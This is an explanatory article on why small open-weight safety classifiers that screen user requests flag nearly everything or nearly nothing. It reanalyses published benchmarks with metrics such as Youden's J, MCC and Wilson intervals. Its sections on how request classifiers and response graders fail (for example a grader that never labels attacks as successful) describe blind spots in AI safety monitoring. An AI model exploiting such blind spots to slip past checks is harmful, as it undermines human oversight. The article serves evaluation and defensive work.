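# Over-refusal and under-refusal in small open-weight safety classifiers: why weak models flag everything or nothing

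## What a request classifier decides and the two ways it fails

A request classifier is a model that checks whether a user's request breaks a stated policy before an AI system acts on it. The policy may be a company's list of things its staff must not ask for, a platform's rules on hate speech, or a general catalogue of harms. The classifier flags requests it judges to be violations, which usually leads to a refusal or a review. Many organisations use a small open-weight language model for this job, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Such models are cheap and run locally, but some flag almost every request and others pass almost every violation.

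Over-flagging affects users whose requests are compliant (allowed by the policy), and they experience it as over-refusal. Under-flagging lets violations through to the main system, which may carry them out. From the outside, this looks like under-refusal.

### The classifier's place in the system

A request classifier checks the user's message before the language model runs. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, a documentation page for the NeMo Guardrails software library, lists this check alongside checks on retrieved documents, the course of the conversation, calls to outside tools, and the model's answer. Checking the request first matters most when the main system can act as well as talk. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems*, considers an organisation whose users send requests to a powerful model that calls tools and fetches information,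 and that may run on an outside provider's servers. If a request to an outside provider contains a trade secret, a check on the answer would come too late, because the provider would already have the text.

Two requests from the same paper show why the decision is hard. One of the paper's policies forbids users to request access to session cookies or session temporary files. A compliant request begins "I need to store all my current working files, but only temporarily" and asks for the files to be deleted after two days. It uses so much of the policy's vocabulary that a scan for forbidden words would flag it, but the user only wants somewhere to put files. The violating request reads like a routine work instruction. It names a session, asks the system to identify the cookies file there, and asks for lines 23 to 400.

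Both requests go through the same check. In NVIDIA's tutorial *Input Rails*, the library inserts the user's message into a prompt that lists ten rules of company policy and ends with "Should the user message be blocked (Yes or No)?" If the model answers yes, the user gets a fixed refusal and the message never reaches the main model; if it answers no, the main model responds. The storage request should get a no and the cookies request a yes. If the model gets both wrong, the first user gets a refusal instead of temporary storage, and the second may get the contents of a cookies file.

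The harm from a missed violation depends on what the main system can access. Cisneros-Velarde's examples range from a user wasting time on files that nobody is allowed to modify to the theft of trade secrets. The harm from over-flagging is less dramatic but more frequent where most users are honest. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark for content moderation models, points to silenced users and overwhelmed human reviewers.

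A flagged request can still get an answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes classifiers on several Claude models that decline a request and, in most cases, report the policy area concerned, such as cyber harm or biological harm. Developers can set the request to retry automatically on another Claude model, which is less capable for some categories. According to the page, benign cybersecurity work and beneficial life-science work can also trigger the classifiers, and the retry gives those users another chance at an answer. Users of the Claude app can also edit the message and try again, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains.

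OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a different arrangement for domains such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers with high recall (they catch most of what they should) pick out the relevant content, and a slower reasoning model then reviews it. A false flag at the first stage leads only to an extra review. An operator can tolerate far fewer false flags when each one triggers an immediate refusal.

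### A flag is different from a refusal by the chat model

The main model can also refuse a request itself, because its developer trained it to decline certain requests. The user may see no difference between this and a block by the classifier. In NVIDIA's tutorial, a flagged message gets the reply "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that", which a chat model could easily have written. The difference is visible in the log, where a flagged message shows only one model call, the policy check.

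Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a response carries the stop reason "refusal" when a classifier intervenes, while the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. The classifier's refusal still counts as a successful response, so an operator who monitors only error rates will not notice it.

Anyone investigating complaints about over-refusal should first find out whether the classifier or the main model is declining requests, since repairing the classifier won't help if the main model is responsible. Published tests can also blur this distinction. XSTest is a suite built around harmless prompts that tend to provoke exaggerated refusals, and Hu reuses its prompts to test classifiers. A chat model's refusal rate on those prompts measures a different component from a classifier's flag rate.

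### General models and guard models

Two kinds of language model are used as request classifiers. The first is a general instruction-tuned model, which its developer has trained to follow all sorts of written instructions. An operator turns it into a classifier with only a prompt that contains the policy and the request and asks whether the request complies. Cisneros-Velarde uses only models of this kind, explaining that an organisation with the resources to host a single model will want it for other tasks as well, and that training a specialised version takes labelled data, time and money.

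The second kind is the guard model, which a developer has trained specifically for safety classification. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical example. The team further trained the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models on more than 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, under a policy with categories such as violence, personal information and self-harm. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) similarly trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 54 million samples.

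A traditional safety classifier, as OpenAI points out, is never given the policy itself. It learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled under the policy, and it has to infer the rule from what the flagged examples have in common. If the policy changes, the developer must retrain the classifier. A general model receives the policy with every request, so the developer can change the policy by editing a paragraph, but the model has not been trained to apply that particular policy.

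Guard models built from language models take their policies in different forms. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows that a prompt for Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models, has one section for the categories of unsafe content and another for the conversation. Shieldstral takes the policy as a yes/no question, such as whether a text promotes violence. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) justifies this by noting that the same content can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard accepts a whole policy written by the developer, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) also supports custom policies. The label "guard model" therefore describes how a model was trained, but not whether it can apply a policy that its training data lacked.

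### Three ways of reading out a verdict

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks a token. An operator can get a verdict from this process in three ways.

The simplest way to get a decision from the model is to have it generate a word and read that word. The prompt in NVIDIA's tutorial produces a yes or a no. The generative version of Qwen3Guard produces "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" and a category of harm. The operator chooses between a strict mode, which treats controversial requests as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. A generated word is easy to handle, but it doesn't show how strongly the model favoured it, so a request that barely tips the model towards "unsafe" gets the same word as a blatant one.

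The second way keeps the degree. The operator looks at the probabilities of the possible verdict tokens and computes a score from them. Calvi and colleagues take the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no", written z_yes and z_no, and calculate

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

The result, s, lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the gap between the two raw scores. If "yes" leads by 2, s is about 0.88; if it leads by 0.5, s is about 0.62; if the two are level, s is 0.5. Shieldstral flags content when s is above 0.5, which means "yes" has the higher score. This gives the operator no advantage over using the generated word unless they move the threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, a request scoring 0.88 would still be flagged, but one scoring 0.62 would pass.

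Hu applies the same idea to both kinds of model. General models choose between option A (flag) and option B (do not flag), and the score is the probability of A, rescaled so that the probabilities of A and B sum to one. For guard models, Hu uses the two words each was trained to produce, such as "safe" and "unsafe" or "yes" and "no". Llama Guard 3 can provide both a written verdict and a score. It writes "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the violated categories, and Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* uses the probability of the first token as the score. Hu also asks the general models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. That number is generated text and much coarser than a probability, but it is still available when a provider hides the token probabilities.

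In the third way, the model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take a policy and a piece of content, produce a chain of reasoning that the developer can inspect, and then give their conclusion. For the cookies request, such a model could first work out that displaying lines of the file means gaining access to it, then compare that with the policy. Reasoning takes time, and Calvi and colleagues object that a long trace makes a classifier much less efficient than one that answers in a single token. Reasoning can also be combined with scoring, as Hu does by having one model reason first and then reading the option probabilities at the point of decision.

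### Why organisations choose small open models

The classifier checks every message, including the great majority that nobody would object to, so it adds delay and computing expense to each one. In NVIDIA's tutorial, a harmless question about vacation days took 1.26 seconds to answer, and the policy check accounted for 0.68 of them because the same hosted model did both jobs. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches. A small model that answers in one token reduces both the delay and the expense.

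The second reason is privacy. A classifier on the organisation's own hardware can stop a request with confidential content before any of it leaves the organisation, whereas a hosted classifier has to receive the content to judge it. Cisneros-Velarde also argues that a less powerful model may be enough, because checking a request against a policy is arguably simpler than planning a series of tool calls. That is plausible for many requests, but the storage and cookies examples suggest that it will not hold for all of them, since judging those two depends on what the user is trying to do and hardly at all on the wording.

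Open weights also let the operator write the policy, read the token scores, move the threshold, train the model further and keep the same version for as long as it works. Current models vary widely in size. Qwen3Guard comes with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. Shieldstral has 3 billion and, according to Mistral, runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. The gpt-oss-safeguard models have 20 and 120 billion, though the larger one is small only compared with the systems it might protect. All three families use the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

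### The four outcomes and the basic rates

However the verdict comes out, it ends as a flag or a pass, and the request was either a violation or compliant. That makes four possible outcomes. Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 requests, of which 100 are violations, with these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
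| Compliant requests | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |

"Positive" here means flagged, and "true" means the verdict was right. The cookies request belongs in the top row and the storage request in the bottom row.

Recall is the share of violations the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the miss rate. The false-positive rate is the share of compliant requests it flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. An over-flagging classifier has a high false-positive rate, and an under-flagging one has low recall. Neither number is informative alone, because a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall and one that flags nothing has a false-positive rate of zero.

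Prevalence is the share of requests that are violations, 10% in this example. Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from one row of the table, so a change in prevalence does not by itself alter them, but it does change how many errors of each kind the operator has to deal with. Test sets often have a prevalence near one half, while the prevalence in live traffic can be very different. Cisneros-Velarde's test set has 106 violations among 225 requests, and Hu deliberately balances the two classes.

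Published figures do not always follow these definitions, so the denominator is worth checking. Cisneros-Velarde reports each outcome as a percentage of all requests, so a classifier that wrongly flagged all 119 compliant requests in that benchmark would show a false-positive figure of about 53%, although its false-positive rate as usually defined would be 100%. The paper also counts a true positive only when the classifier names the policy that the request violates, so a violation flagged under the wrong policy does not count, even though the classifier has kept it from reaching the main system.

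## Recognising a classifier that flags everything or nothing

A classifier that flags nearly every request, or nearly none, is degenerate because its output hardly depends on the request's content. A classifier that passes everything can still score well on a test set of mostly compliant requests, as can one that flags everything on a test set of mostly violations. The checks below start with a count that needs no labels, then move on to scores that need the full confusion table, which lists the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

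### Counting the flags

The first check is to run the classifier on a set of requests and compare the share it flags, f, with the prevalence of violations, p. When f is below p, recall cannot exceed f/p, because there are too few flags to cover the violations even if every flag is right. When f is above p, the false-positive rate is at least (f − p)/(1 − p), because the surplus flags must fall on compliant requests. A rough estimate of p is enough for this check.

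The benchmark by Cisneros-Velarde, the source of the storage and cookies requests, has examples of both failures. Cisneros-Velarde tests six general models on the 225 requests with 13 prompting procedures, which makes 78 combinations. In 18 of these, the model flagged every request, so the false-positive rate was 100%. All 18 involve models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. In another combination, Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the six, flagged only 8 requests. The set contains 105 violations, so the model's recall was at most 8/105, or 7.6%, even if all 8 were violations.

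However, a reasonable number of flags doesn't show that a classifier is accurate, and checking its accuracy requires labelled requests. With a different prompting procedure, the same model flagged 111 requests, very close to the number of violations, but 50 of those it flagged were compliant. Tossing a coin for each request would give about 112 flags, 60 of them on compliant requests.

### What the two constant answers score

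Once there are labels, most reports give accuracy or F1. Accuracy is the share of requests that the classifier gets right. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged requests that really are violations:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Both scores have a level that a constant answer reaches without reading anything. A classifier that never flags gets every compliant request right and every violation wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − p. One that always flags has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, which gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p).

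| Prevalence | Accuracy, never flagging | Accuracy, always flagging | F1, always flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.95 |

A classifier that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test set, which can look like a mediocre but usable result. On a test set made up mostly of harmful prompts, it can score 0.95.

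Choosing a threshold to maximise F1 can also make a weak classifier flag everything. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) considers an uninformative classifier, which gives every item the same score. If a test set contains a violations, at prevalence p, and the classifier flags c requests at random, its expected F1 is 2cp/(a + c). This increases with c, so whenever p is above zero, the classifier gets its best expected F1 by flagging everything. The cause is that F1 has no term for true negatives, so correctly passing a compliant request improves the score only by avoiding a false positive.

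A classifier that scores below a constant answer is not necessarily useless, though. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two automated judges that look for safety violations in a set of 1,000 samples, 83 of them violations. The first catches 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the other samples, for an accuracy of 85%. The second catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%, for an accuracy of 90%. A classifier that never flagged anything would have scored 91.7%, higher than either judge, without catching a single violation. Comparison with a constant answer can therefore show that a high score may be worthless, but another measure is needed to establish whether a classifier can tell the two kinds of request apart.

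### Youden's J and its relatives

Youden's J is recall minus the false-positive rate. It is 0 for a classifier that flags everything (1 − 1) or nothing (0 − 0), and it averages 0 for a coin toss. A perfect classifier scores 1. A negative score means the classifier flags compliant requests at a higher rate than violations. A change in prevalence alone does not change J, because it affects neither rate.

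Collot and colleagues give J a further meaning that suits the problem of degenerate classifiers well. If the true prevalence is x, the share of requests that a classifier flags is

y = recall · x + false-positive rate · (1 − x).

When the share of requests that are violations rises, the share flagged rises by J times as much. For the Gemma 3 1B configuration with 8 flags, J is about 0.04, so its answer hardly depends on the request. If violations rose from 10% of its traffic to 60%, the share it flagged would rise by only about two percentage points.

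Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the true-negative rate (one minus the false-positive rate). It equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks classifiers exactly as J does, and a classifier that gives every input the same answer always scores 0.5. Collot and colleagues recommend reporting it because people are used to a scale from 0 to 1. They simulated 100,000 choices between three judges, where the best judge was the one that best ranked AI models by how often they commit violations. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. Balanced accuracy could be expected to do well at this task because J is the slope in the equation above. An operator who must block requests one at a time has other trade-offs to weigh.

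The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the true labels and the classifier's answers, with both written as zeros and ones:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, and *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* gives its expected value for a coin toss as 0. If a classifier flags everything or nothing, the formula yields zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, prefer MCC to balanced accuracy and to J, which they call bookmaker informedness. Unlike those two measures, MCC is also higher when most of a classifier's flags are right, so it depends on prevalence. A classifier with a recall of 92.4% and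 a false-positive rate of 45.8% has an MCC of 0.50 when just under half the requests are violations and 0.09 when 1% are. Its J is 0.47 in both cases.

Unlike accuracy and F1, all three scores reveal when a classifier gives every request the same answer. J is the easiest to use because a value near zero means the same thing on every test set. But J describes the classifier only at its current threshold, so a model that ranks requests well can also have a J near zero if its threshold is badly placed.

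### Reading a published table

Cisneros-Velarde's benchmark, first released in February 2026, suits these checks because its main score is accuracy and its classes are almost balanced. Its nine policies cover internal data, malicious or executable code, the system's own safety rules, and protected destinations. People wrote all the requests, 25 for each policy. Each violating request breaks exactly one policy, and the author chose compliant requests that resemble the policy in wording or meaning, so most are hard negatives. The six models are gpt-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 1B.

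The tables split violations into three groups. A violation counts as a true positive (TP) only if the model names the right policy. The version published in July 2026 defines FN as a violation that the model classifies as compliant, and FN* as one that it flags under at least one wrong policy. An FN* is still stopped, so recall in the usual sense is (TP + FN*) divided by all violations.

The paper's accuracy is stricter because it counts only true positives and true negatives. A classifier that passes everything scores about 53%, the share of compliant requests. One that flags every request under all nine policies scores 0%, because it never singles out the right policy. Flagging everything under a single well-chosen policy would still score only about 6%, since no policy accounts for more than 14 of the violations. The measure therefore gives a model that leans towards passing requests an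 advantage of nearly fifty points over one that leans towards flagging them.

Before computing anything else, it is worth checking that the rows add up. All figures are percentages of 225, so multiplying by 2.25 gives counts. Each compliant request must be either a false positive or a true negative, and these two columns should have the same total in every row. In most rows the total is 53.33%, or 120 requests, which leaves 105 violations. (The text of the paper gives 119 and 106, a difference too small to matter here.)

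Thirteen of the 78 rows miss this total by four requests or more, including the rows for all six models under two of the procedures, "Two Arguments with Policy Association" and "Convincing Decision with Both". In seven of the thirteen, the false positives outnumber the compliant requests. The row for Gemma 3 4B under the first of these procedures gives 100% false positives, which would require 225 compliant requests. A row for Gemma 3 1B under the simplest procedure gives 223 violations flagged under a wrong policy, but the benchmark contains only 105 violations. The FN* figures are unusually low in the twelve rows from the two procedures, so violations flagged under a wrong policy may have been counted as false positives there. Whatever the reason, these rows can't be used to calculate recall or a false-positive rate as the paper defines its terms.

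### Three classifiers with nearly the same accuracy

The three highest accuracies in the paper are 55.11% for gpt-oss-120B and 53.33% each for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 1B. All three rows add up correctly. The table below converts them to counts and adds the two constant answers and Mistral 7B, whose highest accuracy was 49.78%. It shows each model under its most accurate procedure: "Single Prompting" for gpt-oss-120B and Mistral 7B, "Sequential Prompting with Both" for Llama 3.1 8B, and "Two Arguments with Both" for Gemma 3 1B.

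| Classifier | Flags (of 225) | Violations flagged (of 105) | Compliant requests flagged (of 120) | Paper's accuracy | J | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53.33% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 8 | 6 | 2 | 53.33% | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 | 32 | 23 | 53.33% | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 152 | 97 | 55 | 55.11% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 138 | 92 | 46 | 49.78% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
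| Flags everything under all policies | 225 | 105 | 120 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and the large model are within two points of one another in accuracy, but they behave very differently. Gemma 3 1B has exactly the accuracy of a classifier that never flags, and it very nearly is one, since it let 99 of the 105 violations through. Llama 3.1 8B has the same accuracy, but it flags a fair number of requests and picks them only a little better than chance. The large model catches most violations but also flags almost half of the compliant requests, which would be intolerable in many deployments. Even so, its answers clearly depend on the content of the requests.

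MCC is less helpful than J for the models at the bottom of this table. Gemma 3 1B has almost the same MCC as Llama 3.1 8B because six of Gemma's eight flags were right, but catching six of 105 violations makes no practical difference to an operator.

Cisneros-Velarde concludes that the results motivate the use of smaller models, partly because the 1B and 8B models come second on accuracy and partly because the smaller model has the higher best accuracy in both the Llama and the Gemma families. The first reason fails when those accuracies are compared with the accuracy of never flagging. The second fails when the models are compared on J, because the larger model in each family then scores higher. Among the rows whose figures add up, the best J is 0.39 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.16 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.26 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.16 for Gemma 3 1B.

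Mistral 7B's result is better support for small models, although its accuracy in the paper is below the never-flagging baseline. Its J of 0.49 is the highest in the benchmark, slightly above that of gpt-oss-120B, which is about seventeen times its size. The larger model names the right policy more often, for 59 of the 97 violations it flags, compared with 38 of 92 for Mistral 7B. On this evidence, an operator who must tell users which rule they broke has reason to prefer gpt-oss-120B, but one who only needs to stop the request does not.

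The author cautions that at Gemma 3 1B's best accuracy, true positives make up less than 1% of requests, and that the model's highest share of true positives, 9.33%, comes with a simpler procedure and much lower accuracy. (The text attributes the result to "Two Arguments with Request Plan", but the figures are in the row for "Two Arguments with Both".) The February version adds that the advantage of smaller models may not hold for true positives, true negatives and missed violations taken separately. The paper counts a low share of missed violations as relevant only if accuracy is at least 40%, or the model's own best where that is lower. This rules out most classifiers that flag everything, but there is no matching rule for classifiers that flag nothing, which pass the 40% mark easily.

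The July version adds an F1 score, calculated for each policy and then averaged over the nine. This reveals how poorly Gemma performs, with a score of 0.06. Llama 3.1 8B gets 0.36, close to the 0.40 of gpt-oss-120B, and the paper cites this as further support for small models. Llama's score does reflect a real strength, because when it flags a violation, it names the right policy in 23 of 32 cases. But it misses 73 violations. Its average also hides large differences between policies, with an F1 of 0.86 for business plans and financial data but zero for three others, including trade secrets.

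### Counting every label

A classifier with more than two labels, such as Qwen3Guard with its three verdicts, can appear to work well overall while never using one of its labels. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, found this in models that grade a chat model's responses to harmful requests as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Those models do not check requests before the main model runs, but an unused label can go unnoticed in the same way in either task.

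In one of the study's sets, eight graders read the same 900 answers from Gemma 3 12B, and Bin Safi compared them with a reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the reference on 78.0% of the answers. Its label counts, next to those of the reference and one other grader, show what the agreement figure hides:

| Grader | Refused | Evaded | Complied | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
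| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 644 | 121 | 128 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 591 | 144 | 164 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 720 | 180 | 0 | 0 |

Llama never labelled an answer as compliance. Of the 128 answers that the reference labelled as compliance, it labelled 96 as evasion and 32 as refusal. Anyone who relied on its labels would have reported that no attack succeeded. Agreement was still high because most answers in the set are refusals, which are easy to recognise. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.45, which is unimpressive but does not reveal that Llama never used one of the classes.

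Human annotations make it unlikely that the reference, which is itself a language model, was the one in error. On a sample from the same set, weighted to represent the whole, annotators found compliance in 28% of answers, compared with 15% for the reference.

Bin Safi requires a grader to exceed a "competence floor", which is the agreement with the reference that a grader would get by always giving the reference's most common label. Here that label is refusal, and the floor is 644 out of 900, or 71.6%. Llama 3.1 8B exceeds it. ALLaM, a 7-billion-parameter model with the opposite fault, fell below the floor on another set of 900 answers. It labelled 435 as compliance and agreed with the reference on only 40.7%, where the floor was 47.2%.

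Bin Safi finds neglected labels by comparing graders with one another. The rule applies to a label only if, among graders above the floor, the one that uses it second most often gives it to at least 10% of the items. It then raises an alarm for any grader that uses the label at most a third as often as that second grader. For compliance in the set above, the second-highest count is 164, so the limit is about 54. Llama 3.1 8B (0), Gemma 2 9B (8) and Qwen3-8B (51) fall below it, but Llama 3.3 70B (67) does not. The rule needs no human labels, but some of the graders must be sound, because it would miss a label that all of them neglect.

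The study does not show that small request classifiers neglect labels as often as the models it tested. Bin Safi asked for one of four words, and did not test yes/no rubrics or models fine-tuned for safety classification. The same check works for request classifiers with no extra effort. With two labels, the check is again the flag count, and with more than two, it means printing one number per label, or per policy, beside any overall score.

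### How much a small test set can settle

Every rate in this section is an estimate from a limited number of requests. The sample size for recall is the number of violations, and for the false-positive rate it is the number of compliant requests. This follows from the definitions, and Anglin (2026) stresses it in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. A test set of 1,000 requests with 20 violations therefore provides very little information about recall.

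The textbook margin of error works badly where degenerate classifiers are found, at rates near 0 or 1. It takes the observed rate r and adds and subtracts 1.96·√(r(1 − r)/n). For Gemma 3 1B, with 2 false positives among 120 compliant requests, this gives a range from −0.6% to 4.0%, and no rate can be negative. For a classifier that flags none of 20 violations it gives a range of zero width, as if 20 requests had settled the matter. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 items. They and Anglin both recommend the Wilson interval, among other methods. For x flags among n requests it is

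(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) · √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4), with z = 1.96.

The interval is 0.5% to 5.9% for Gemma's false-positive rate and 2.6% to 11.9% for its recall, which was 6 out of 105. When a classifier flags none of n violations, the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). With 20 violations that limit is 16%, so a classifier with a true recall of 16% could plausibly flag none of them.

J needs an interval of its own, because it is a difference between two rates. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a simulation that takes a few lines of code: draw many plausible values of recall from a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + violations flagged and 1 + violations passed, do the same for the false-positive rate, subtract, and keep the middle 95% of the differences. They also mention a hybrid score method, which combines the two Wilson intervals. By that method the 95% intervals for J in the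 benchmark are:

| Classifier | J | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.04 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.22 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.47 | 0.35 to 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.49 | 0.38 to 0.59 |

The gap between the first two and the last two is reliable, but the order within each pair is uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B is barely distinguishable from a classifier that gives every input the same answer.

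These intervals are probably still too narrow. They treat the requests as independent, but the 25 requests for each policy are related, and a model that misreads a policy may fail on many of them. Anglin's correction for grouped data multiplies the width by √(1 + ρ(B − 1)), where B is the number of items per group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are. With about 12 violations per policy and a ρ of 0.1, the interval for recall becomes roughly 45% wider. Picking each model's best result from a dozen procedures on the same requests also inflates every model's score. Results for a single policy are even less certain. A classifier that misses all 12 violations of one policy could have a true recall of up to 24% on it.

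Anglin tabulates how many items a test set needs for an interval of a given width. If the expected recall is 90%, a 95% interval of plus or minus ten points takes about 40 violations, and one of plus or minus five points takes about 145. At an expected recall of 80%, these rise to 61 and 245. Forty violations are enough to recognise a classifier that flags nothing, but choosing between two working classifiers takes several hundred, preferably with the same requests for both so that differences in difficulty cancel out.

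## What tests of small open models have found

In Safety-Flag, Hu gave six general open models the same items from seven public benchmarks. Two models of almost the same size failed in opposite ways. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Three other models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fell in between. The number of parameters alone seems unlikely to explain why a model tends towards flagging everything or nothing.

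### One size, both failures

Safety-Flag takes 198 to 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, and about half the items are harmful. BeaverTails pairs a prompt with a response, Ethics describes actions that may be immoral, ToxiGen contains statements about social groups, and ToxiChat collects offensive dialogue. XSTest, WildGuard and Aegis are closest to what a request classifier handles, because they consist of user prompts (and, in Aegis, some longer interactions). The table shows Hu's results averaged over all seven benchmarks and over those three.

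| Model | False-positive rate, seven sets | Miss rate, seven sets | J, seven sets | False-positive rate, prompt sets | Miss rate, prompt sets | J, prompt sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.08 | 83% | 8% | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.50 | 43% | 7% | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.65 | 30% | 6% | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.59 | 16% | 19% | 0.65 |
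| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.36 | 19% | 23% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.73 | 22% | 8% | 0.70 |

Llama-3.1-8B comes close to flagging everything. It flagged 97% of the harmless XSTest prompts and every compliant item in Ethics. OLMo-2-7B misses harmful user prompts about as often as it flags harmless ones, and its J on user prompts matches that of much better-balanced models. Most of its misses are on other material, where it missed 94% of the harmful items in BeaverTails, 79% in Ethics and 72% in ToxiGen. Adding ToxiChat to the prompt sets would raise its miss rate on prompts to about a third. An operator who looked only at the overall average would reject OLMo as a request classifier because of failures that occur mainly on other text.

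Two ToxiGen items illustrate the errors. Llama and Mistral both flagged one in which the writer describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. OLMo passed the other, which contains no slur but says that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Gemma-2-9B judged both correctly.

Hu checked whether the error directions were accidents of the sample. Across 25 combinations of model and benchmark, each run with three random seeds, neither error rate had a standard deviation above 0.012. Such low variation is expected because the models always picked their most probable answer. Dropping any one benchmark left the order of the models unchanged, and samples of 50 items per benchmark still gave every model the same direction. These checks show that the averages are stable for this mixture of content and this prompt, but they don't cover cases where several kinds of content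 are removed together, as in the right half of the table. Exchanging the two answer letters also reversed some of the directions for Gemma and OLMo.

Llama doesn't always err in the same direction either. In Cisneros-Velarde's benchmark, the same model missed most violations with the procedure that made it most accurate. The label "over-flagger" therefore applies to a model only with a particular prompt and task.

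### Guards built on the same models

Safety-Flag also includes four guard models, three of which share a base with a general model in the test. Llama Guard 3 8B comes from Llama 3.1, ShieldGemma 9B from Gemma 2, and WildGuard from a version of Mistral 7B. The models in each pair are the same size, so comparing them is a better test of how much size matters than comparing unrelated models. Hu left Ethics out of the guard comparison because these guards are not meant to detect immoral actions, so the figures below cover the other six sets.

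| General model | False-positive rate | Miss rate | J | Guard on the same base | False-positive rate | Miss rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 9% | 0.09 | Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 35% | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% | 8% | 0.65 | ShieldGemma 9B | 4% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 11% | 0.49 | WildGuard 7B | 13% | 11% | 0.76 |

All three guards flag far fewer benign items than their general counterparts. For Llama, the false-positive rate falls by 77 points, and missed violations become the main fault. J rises in two pairs but falls for Gemma, so guard training does not guarantee better discrimination on content outside the guard's own policy. The comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because each guard also used its own prompt and policy, and WildGuard had trained on data that overlaps with its namesake benchmark, but the number of parameters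 cannot explain the differences.

### Guards that score below a constant answer

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guards on English and Chinese prompts. The unsafe prompts came from S-Eval, which covers nine kinds of risk and ten attack strategies, and the safe ones from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Three large models labelled each prompt by majority vote. Of the 1,993 distinct prompts, 57% are unsafe, so a guard that flagged all of them would have an F1 of about 0.73. The scored set has 5,000 entries, including repeats, and the rates published for one guard imply that about 53% are unsafe. On that set, flagging everything would give an F1 of about 0.70.

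| Guard | Parameters | Year | Training examples | F1 on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 7B | 2023 | 13,997 | 0.40 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B | 2024 | – | 0.48 |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 2024 | 10,500 | 0.49 |
| ShieldGemma | 9B | 2024 | 10,500 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 2025 | – | 0.67 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8B | 2024 | – | 0.70 |
| *Always flagging* | | | | *0.70–0.73* |
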